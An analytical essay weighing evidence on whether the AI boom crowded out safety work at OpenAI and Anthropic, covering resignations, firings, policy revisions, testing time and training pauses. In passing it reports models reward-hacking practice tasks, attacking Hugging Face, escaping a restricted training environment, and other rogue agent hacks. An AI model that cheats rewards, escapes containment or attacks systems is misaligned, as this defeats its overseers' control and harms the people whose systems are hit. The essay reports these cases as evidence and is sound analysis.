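When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote in posts quoted by Lawfare that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and "struggling for compute". He added that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

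Leike's is probably the most useful of the public resignation statements, because he was describing his own team's budget and Kahn's sources later gave much the same account. But a team leader knows only about his own refused requests. If chips were scarce across OpenAI that spring, managers may have been turning down capability researchers too. In that case, the boom could still have caused the shortage, but it would have limited research in general rather than safety research in particular.

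### How many left OpenAI in 2024

Three months later Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. By his estimate, nearly half had left, most of them apparently since the start of the year. Goldman names ten who left, including Leike and Sutskever, and Kokotajlo himself would make eleven, so most of the estimated 14 departures can be checked against names.

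The starting figure of 30 looks plausible too. According to *openai exodus*, a blog post about the 2024 resignations, Leike had described Superalignment in an interview as a team of about 20. Governance researchers like Kokotajlo worked outside that team.

OpenAI replied a day after the story came out. It said it was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. It didn't dispute Kokotajlo's numbers in the reply.

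Ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for the 14 departures, even if it was fairly high across the company. Losing 47% of a group in eight months is equivalent to losing about 61% in a year. If 20% of OpenAI's employees left in an ordinary year (an invented figure), a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, and the chance of losing 14 or more would be well under one in 10,000. This calculation treats each departure as independent, but these weren't, because people often follow a respected leader out. A cluster of departures is therefore less surprising than the calculation suggests.

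Why staff left is less clear than how many left. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned toward products, but he couldn't speak for all of them. His own doubts began before the boardroom crisis of November 2023, and he said the removal of three safety-minded directors "sealed the deal". He also described a chilling effect on people trying to publish research on AGI risks, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. Of the problems he described, only the turn toward products is close to crowding out, since the others are a fight over who controlled the company and limits on publishing.

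He added that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. A year later, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 25 safety staff at OpenAI. If its compiler defined safety staff roughly as Kokotajlo did, the group had recovered about nine of the 14 people it lost, while the company had grown several times over. The elasticity for this narrow group would then be slightly negative from the end of 2023 to September 2025, though this result rests on only two people's estimates.

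### Complaints about publishing, racing and care

Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, objected mainly to restrictions on what he could say in published research. According to Fortune (2024), he also complained that AI companies don't necessarily give safety and security the attention they deserve by default, but he meant the industry in general. Rosie Campbell, a close colleague, cited Brundage's exit as a reason for her own, according to Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*.

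*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned within about a week in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic. In a public letter, he warned of several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and said that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He may have meant commercial pressure, but the letter was about values and is hard to treat as evidence that Anthropic had cut anyone's budget.

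Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September got far more attention. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so his departure reduced Anthropic's capability staff but not its safety staff.

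Coxon's criticism was also narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that he considered the safety work inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, but didn't call it fake. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected it to happen: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This is the same argument as the racing model's, and Coxon had worked at two of the racing companies. But it is a forecast, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic.

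Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A senior employee gains little from saying this in the months before a stock market listing, so his view deserves more weight than a company's assurance that things are fine. Hubinger thinks alignment work isn't keeping up with the danger, but his reply doesn't show that the work would be further ahead if Anthropic had grown more slowly.

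David Robinson complained more directly about the pace of launches. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, he said that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" it was failing to take the care he thought necessary. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. He blamed OpenAI's culture and thought that adding a single rule wouldn't fix it.

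Few people could judge better than Robinson whether launches were rushed. Twelve launches in three and a half years is about one every 15 weeks, and the start and end dates of each review would be excellent evidence. If testing got shorter as revenue rose, the boom would be a likely cause. Without those dates, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI became less careful or stayed equally careful while its models became more dangerous. Robinson's argument partly fits the second explanation, because he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that the errors were becoming more serious.

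Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed the company's safety tests. So in at least that case, OpenAI was still willing to hold back a launch over safety.

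At Anthropic, the complaints are more about dilution. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, which is too small to supply thousands of hires. Again a share is falling, but here it is the share of employees who care about safety, whatever their jobs. That might matter a good deal, because a salesperson who shares the founders' worries may accept a delayed launch more readily than one who doesn't. Anthropic says it remains true to its vision of putting safety and people at the center.

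### The October 2026 firings

By October 1, 2026, OpenAI had fired three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organization OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a program manager.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it didn't disclose the violations or connect the firings with METR or Hugging Face. In a later statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

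The three gave more detail in a joint letter and in separate posts:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it never did.
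- Balesni had worked on OpenAI's commitments to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and the letter said he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

The fired OpenAI employees also denied leaking to The Information concerns about monitoring the Astra model. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they called the stated reasons for their firing pretexts and that OpenAI repeatedly denied this.

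The three may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly against them than it would have against people working on products. To judge that, we would need to know what information was involved and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, also thought the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging a step as drastic as firing them, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026). But he didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence either way, since companies have ordinary reasons not to discuss why they fired someone.

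In an earlier, similar case, OpenAI fired Superalignment researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. thezvi cautions in *OpenAI #8* that the details of the firing come from Aschenbrenner.

The October firings are weak evidence of crowding out. Nobody has reported that OpenAI fired the three to save money or free up staff for products, and three people are about 1.5% of the roughly 200 safety staff it had in March. The harm could be much larger if, as the letter warned, others now hesitate to raise problems or talk to outside auditors, which a headcount wouldn't show. The letter also warned that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR. That didn't happen, since METR is taking part in the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November.

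### Where the leavers went

| Person | Left | Main complaint | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around the time of AGI | founded the AI Futures Project |
| Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | too little compute, products before safety | Anthropic |
| Cullen O'Keefe | OpenAI, 2024 | none known | Institute for Law & AI |
| Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | limits on publishing | planned to start or join a policy non-profit |
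| Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | pressure on values | planned to study poetry |
| Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | racing | left the industry |
| Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | too little care between launches | not known |

Of the complaints in the table, only Leike's is plainly about resources. Robinson's is about time, which is also a resource, and the rest are about trust, strategy or speech.

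Of the people in the table, only Leike went straight to a rival lab, though others not listed, including Schulman, did the same. Such moves don't reduce the labs' total safety effort, and may raise it if the new employer offers more compute. Leaving for a non-profit keeps the person in the field but usually ends their access to unreleased models and large numbers of chips. Kokotajlo and Brundage couldn't have continued the same research from outside, but both wanted to influence policy, which may be easier there. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

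Where Kokotajlo's 14 leavers went would therefore matter as much as how many left. If, for example, five had joined other labs, five had gone to non-profits and four had given up safety work, OpenAI would have lost 14 people, but the labs as a group would have lost nine and the field only four. People who cite the 47% as a loss to AI safety are in effect assuming that all 14 gave up safety work.

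Some staff leave during a boom because labs are competing for the same few people. These moves can still slow safety research, since researchers have to restart their projects without their old lab's code.

### Interviews with ethics staff

Resignation letters show only the views of people who chose to write them. Academics have also interviewed people who do ethics work inside companies, most of whom never made the news.

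*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organizations. Co-author Rumman Chowdhury later led Twitter's ethics team. Interviewees described unclear accountability, incentives that didn't reward responsible AI work, and managers who acted mainly in response to outside pressure. The point about outside pressure fits the way companies founded ethics teams after scandals.

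*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the question, drawing on interviews with 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found it hard to get ethics taken seriously in companies organized around product launches. They struggled to quantify their results when everyone else's goals were numerical. Frequent reorganizations cut them off from colleagues whose trust and knowledge they relied on. Many felt that raising a problem was a personal risk, especially those from marginalized groups.

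The first two complaints fit the cost of delay and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model quite well, but the complaint about reorganizations describes a loss that these economic models leave out. When OpenAI or Microsoft moves safety or ethics staff to new teams without laying anyone off, headcount stays the same, but the staff may spend months finding out whom to talk to. As a hypothetical example, if a company reorganizes every year and each move takes up two months of staff time, it loses a sixth of their work. Engineers lose time in reorganizations too, but someone whose job is persuading other teams probably loses more.

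*It's About Power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 across five continents, many of whom worked outside AI and the big technology companies. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Most knew what bothered them, but they often lacked the power to change it, because they couldn't risk their jobs or because the company's incentives worked against the change.

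All three studies appeared by mid-2023, so they mostly describe the years before the generative AI boom. They are good evidence that pressure from launches and metrics hinders ethics staff, but they can't show that this pressure rises in a boom, because none of them interviewed the same people during both a boom and a slower period. Most of their subjects also worked outside the frontier labs' safety teams. A researcher with a separate team, a budget and a list of publications may be much less affected by launch dates than someone trying to persuade a product manager.

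### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave a lab unhappy have more reason to make a public statement than those who leave satisfied. Suppose 100 people leave, 20 of them because safety lacked resources. If half of those 20 say so publicly and 5% of the other 80 publish something friendly, readers see 10 critical statements and 4 friendly ones. About 71% of the statements are then critical, although only 20% of the people who left had the complaint.

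Legal agreements can reverse the balance of public statements. If they cut the share of 20 critics who speak from half to a tenth, readers see 2 critical statements instead of 10, alongside 4 friendly ones, even though conditions inside the lab haven't changed. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories offered few details. The agreements may have kept them from saying more, or they may have had few details to offer.

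Shares have a similar effect, and a boom makes it stronger. Kokotajlo gave up OpenAI equity worth 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing a promise not to criticize the company. Fewer people will do that as the shares become more valuable. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he has nothing to gain from its valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he criticized just as harshly.

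Employees risk much less money by criticizing their company once they have sold their shares. iFeng reports that some readers of Robinson's essay wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they had held and sold. The demand is a little unfair to people with real concerns, but share sales do make resignation counts harder to interpret over time. A stock market listing lets many employees sell within a few months. A wave of criticism afterwards might mean that conditions had become worse, or only that more people could afford to speak.

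News coverage also favors well-known companies. Several researchers have left Google over safety too, according to Mills, but OpenAI's departures are far better known. A ranking of labs by number of public complaints would therefore partly reflect how famous they are. It would also make a lab such as xAI look better than it should, as a count of closed teams would, because xAI has few safety staff to complain.

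Some testimony is less vulnerable to these biases. A first-hand account of a particular refused request, from someone who had money to lose, is stronger evidence than a general judgment about culture. Leike's complaint about compute meets most of these criteria, and several people confirmed it. Coxon's admission that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety is also fairly credible, because it weakened his own case.

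A survey would be better still, but no one seems to have published one that asks safety and capability staff at frontier labs the same questions about their resources. It wouldn't need to be large. If managers had refused a request for compute in the past year from 60% of safety researchers and 40% of capability researchers, about 97 replies from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. OpenAI alone had about 200 safety staff in March. An outside body would have to run the survey and keep the answers anonymous, and the lab would have to promise not to try to identify respondents. Repeating the survey each year would show whether the gap widened as the company grew.

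## What company leaders promise and do under competition

No AI company publishes how much of its leaders' time goes to safety, so outsiders have to infer it from what leaders write and decide. Decisions that cost money are better evidence than written statements, which cost little. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened some of their written commitments, yet both gave up training time for safety in 2026.

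### OpenAI's mission and who answers for safety

As a non-profit, OpenAI had to state its mission every year in a tax filing. For 2016 and 2017, it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". For 2022 and 2023, its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 filing, released in November 2025, this was shortened to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the last change came as the company restructured for investors, whose $6.6 billion would otherwise have turned into debt.

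OpenAI dropped the word "safely" and a promise about financial return from its mission statement. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies non-profits, was the first to notice. He thinks the change signals that profit now ranks above safety, and that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for something their missions don't mention. OpenAI says the new words "serve the same goal". Its charter had already used nearly the same sentence since 2018.

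I don't think we can learn much about OpenAI's safety effort from its mission statement. The word "safely" first appeared in the filing for 2022, and it was still there in 2023, when OpenAI was giving its Superalignment team far less compute than people expected. Ebrahim's point about accountability doesn't depend on the statement reflecting safety effort, because critics can quote a word in the mission even if the board ignores it.

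Who supervised safety at OpenAI is more informative. In May 2024, Altman and three other directors, together half of OpenAI's board, took charge of the Safety and Security Committee. The Information wrote at the time that the new structure seemed to put more power directly under him. He later left the committee but still directly oversaw the safety and security teams until March 2026. The Information reported that he then told staff he was giving up that role to focus on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". The July merger then put the safety teams under research.

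This is fairly direct evidence that the boom crowded safety out of a leader's own time. It created urgent work for the chief executive, and safety was among the jobs he gave up to do it. It is less clear how much the safety teams lost, since he may not have supervised them closely. In the same message, Altman also said OpenAI would wind down a product, its Sora video app, which employees had complained was using too much compute.

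### Rules about when to stop

Frontier safety policies are more specific than mission statements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies and found that nine included conditions for halting a model's release and eight included conditions for halting its development. xAI's policy included conditions for halting release but not development.

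In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment, and would still keep its own safeguards more protective. There is a reasonable case for this clause, because withholding a dangerous ability protects fewer people once a rival is selling it. But if every lab adopted the clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them, much as in the racing models.

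Anthropic made a bigger change. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and required safeguards at each. If a model's abilities outran the safeguards, Anthropic had to pause or delay training. Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, removed that requirement and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company now publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", along with risk reports every three to six months.

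Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, which was too little to prove either danger or safety.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. A RAND report described the strongest level of protection against theft by states as "currently not possible".

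Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost. This reason matters most here because it is the most closely tied to the boom. The third reason overlaps with it, since a safeguard is harder to adopt alone if rivals can win customers by skipping it.

The main criticism is that Anthropic now relies on its own judgment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) want Anthropic to restore the commitment. They also fault OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally, and think such changes have "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

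Anthropic has also been revising the policy more often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026. Some of these may be minor corrections, but Anthropic is less constrained by rules it revises about every five weeks than it would be by a law.

### Time for testing

The public figures on testing time come mostly from OpenAI's staff and outside testers. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had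 a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Going from six months to a week is a cut of about 96%, but the two periods may not cover the same work. GPT-4's six months included both testing and improvement before release, while o3's week is how long certain people had access to the model. A fair comparison would use the same tests for each model and count the hours experts spent as well as the days.

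Automation also helps with only some tests. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people do dangerous biology, and says more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. OpenAI has recently launched a model about every 15 weeks, so at least one newer model would come out during a six-month study.

Checks during training can fall behind too. Anthropic trains models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 it was creating practice tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and some tasks let the model earn rewards by cheating. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system, flagging problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use.

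That is one of the clearest accounts of capability work growing faster than safety work inside a frontier lab. Anthropic had been expanding its checks throughout, but too slowly, so this isn't quite crowding out. Managers then stopped the growth in capability work until the checks caught up, as a critic would want. Even so, Anthropic later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training.

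### Costs the labs have already paid

Anthropic and OpenAI both made sacrifices for safety in 2026. Most of the details come from the companies themselves, mainly from Anthropic's account of its security work and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| Start | Company | Decision | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | discarded some training of its Mythos Preview model after signs of cheating | three days of training |
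| April | Anthropic | kept Mythos from the general public | about two months, until a safer version |
| April | Anthropic | froze changes to practice tasks | about a month |
| April | Anthropic | moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features | mostly until early summer |
| August | Anthropic | disclosed a pause in higher-risk reinforcement learning | several weeks |
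| August | OpenAI | slowed the release of its Astra model | no end date given |
| August | OpenAI | disclosed a pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | two weeks |
| September | OpenAI | paused training again after another model escaped a restricted training environment | not known |

Gizmodo notes that Anthropic moved the engineers around the time it decided not to release Mythos. By late May, the company thought its safeguards had improved enough for a wide release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the escape that led to OpenAI's second pause happened on September 20.

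OpenAI's August pause was partial. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause on August 18. Altman said a new model was still coming soon and that the delay would affect later releases, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. OpenAI also said it was moving safety and alignment work into its new secure environments before other work. In 2024, by contrast, Superalignment's members said they had to wait for compute.

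The cost of these decisions is hard to estimate. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1 billion every two weeks, but it kept selling its existing models during the pause. It lost only the extra revenue that a later model would have earned by arriving two weeks earlier, probably much less than $1 billion. At a hypothetical $1 million per engineer per year, 150 engineers working for three months cost Anthropic about $38 million, or 0.3% of its revenue for that quarter. Pausing most new features probably cost it far more.

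OpenAI's new monitoring is also an ongoing expense. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is separate from the 20% it promised Superalignment, and it is not a share of OpenAI's total compute. If the monitored work used a quarter of research compute, monitoring would add about 5% to research compute, nearly as much as the 6% that Anthropic reported for safety research. A boom that produces more agents to monitor would raise this kind of safety spending almost automatically.

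Some online commenters quoted by Yicai suspected a marketing exercise, or thought that safety might become a standard excuse for disappointing training runs. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. But OpenAI's investors were already unhappy with its growth, so telling them about a delay carried some risk. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, offered another motive, saying that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. A company can take safety seriously partly because its staff will otherwise quit, and a boom strengthens that threat by giving them other places to work.

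Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. At the end of August, it disclosed that it had paused higher-risk training for several weeks, probably including the week of that statement. The statement and the disclosure are compatible because Anthropic had paused some practice tasks rather than whole models. Readers can learn little from the word "pause" unless the company also lists what it stopped.

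### Models kept inside the company

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some thought training should stop. Researchers and employees feared executives would choose profit over safety.

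OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security.

A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, but this doesn't necessarily slow its capability research. Its own researchers can still use the model, and the chips that would have served it to customers can run experiments. In Gan's model of a lab, holding back a release moves compute from customers to research, which could increase the danger if none of that compute goes to safety. Delaying pretraining is better evidence of restraint because it pushes back the next model.

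A company may also keep a model internal for reasons other than safety. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes two internal models covered in Anthropic's August 2026 report. One was broadly similar to existing Mythos models, so there may have been little point in selling it. The other was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Counting unreleased models would therefore overstate how much revenue the company had given up for safety.

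### Promises that depend on others

Leaders have so far promised much more than they have done. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build a system that could slow AI development if necessary. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Pachocki warned in September that labs might need to slow down as AI did more of the research and became harder to monitor.

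Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from the same autumn, proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI development, and coordinating with China while keeping export controls. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step and has begun working with evaluators. The other two require governments to act.

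*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. Amodei writes that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise depends on Anthropic's own judgment, and he names no test result that would trigger it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for labs and governments to act together to pace AI development, with concrete proposals to follow.

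The Future of Life Institute objects that the pauses proposed by mid-2026 would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to stop first. They can answer that stopping alone would give the lead to a less careful competitor. If that is true, their conditional promises are sincere, but the promises don't show what the companies would give up on their own.

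Amodei argues that a leading position makes Anthropic's safety work more effective. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts a good practice, recruits and customers reward it, and rivals copy it. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of its first one, which supports his argument. But the argument also gives Anthropic a safety reason to keep growing, so it will tend to favor restraint that preserves the company's lead.

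Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, challenged Amodei over this in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their exchange. Calvin listed Anthropic's $500 billion in compute deals, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, its weaker scaling policy, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Amodei answered with a list of the company's sacrifices, including strict filters against biological weapons, the delay to Mythos, and support for California's AI law when regulation was unpopular. He called the compute deals ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and conceded that the company could have handled the draft bill better.

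Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The lists also cover different things. Buying compute is weak evidence about safety unless we know how the company divides it, and lobbying for a law isn't safety work inside the lab. The filters and the Mythos delay are the most directly relevant of Amodei's examples, and both are evidence against the claim that the boom crowded out safety effort.

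### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's index tries to judge promises and conduct together. A panel of experts reviews evidence on each company and grades the company from A to F. The institute has published four editions.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
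| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| *Number of indicators* | *42* | *33* | *35* | *37* |

Four of the five companies had better grades in 2026 than in 2024, during a period of very rapid growth. This doesn't fit the idea that a boom makes safety practices worse at every company. But the institute changed its indicators between editions, and a company can raise its grade by publishing more about what it already does. The grades also don't measure the share of staff or money that goes to safety.

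Small changes in grade are even weaker evidence of a response to commercial pressure. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. If the index's seven reviewers and six domains all counted equally, one reviewer raising OpenAI by a full letter in one domain would have added about 0.024 and restored the C+. The 2026 edition also added indicators for safety incidents and military use, so a grade could fall without any change in how a company tested its models.

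xAI's drop is more meaningful, since the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. In the domain covering threats to humanity's survival, no company did better than D+. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the grades take no account of the summer's incidents or of the pauses that followed.

### What leaders respond to

Revenue does not explain the timing of the pauses well. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed pauses in the same month, with OpenAI first. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion, while OpenAI took in $6.7 billion and had an operating loss of $12.3 billion. If labs slowed down only when they could easily afford it, OpenAI should have been much less willing to pause.

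The timing of the companies' safety measures fits demonstrated danger much better. Anthropic discarded training after it saw cheating, and moved engineers to security when it realized how capable Mythos was. OpenAI slowed down after its models attacked Hugging Face and again after the escape in September. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack also prompted Anthropic to investigate, and it found three incidents of its own. American coal mines reacted similarly to nearby disasters.

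The evidence is biased toward this explanation, because a lab has good reason to announce a pause after an embarrassing incident but little reason to disclose a rushed test when nothing went wrong. Reacting to accidents is also a risky way to run a safety program. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

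Competition and money explain the changes to companies' written safety commitments better than they explain the pauses. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" during a restructuring that its investors required, and Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its commitment to pause. Regulation, by contrast, has mostly led companies to publish more safety documents. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller safety policies as American and European deadlines approached, though the policies sometimes lacked measurable thresholds or truly independent audits. Calvin complained that Anthropic's framework for complying with such laws contained nothing binding on models used only inside the company, where several of the 2026 incidents began.

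Governments can also restrain a company directly. In June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the safeguarded successor to Mythos, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. The suspension was the government's decision, so it isn't evidence of Anthropic's priorities and doesn't belong on Amodei's list or Calvin's.

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. Astra showed how much the old requirement for safeguards during development can delay a launch. Keeping that requirement just as strict while preparing for a stock market listing would test OpenAI's leaders more than a two-week pause after an accident.
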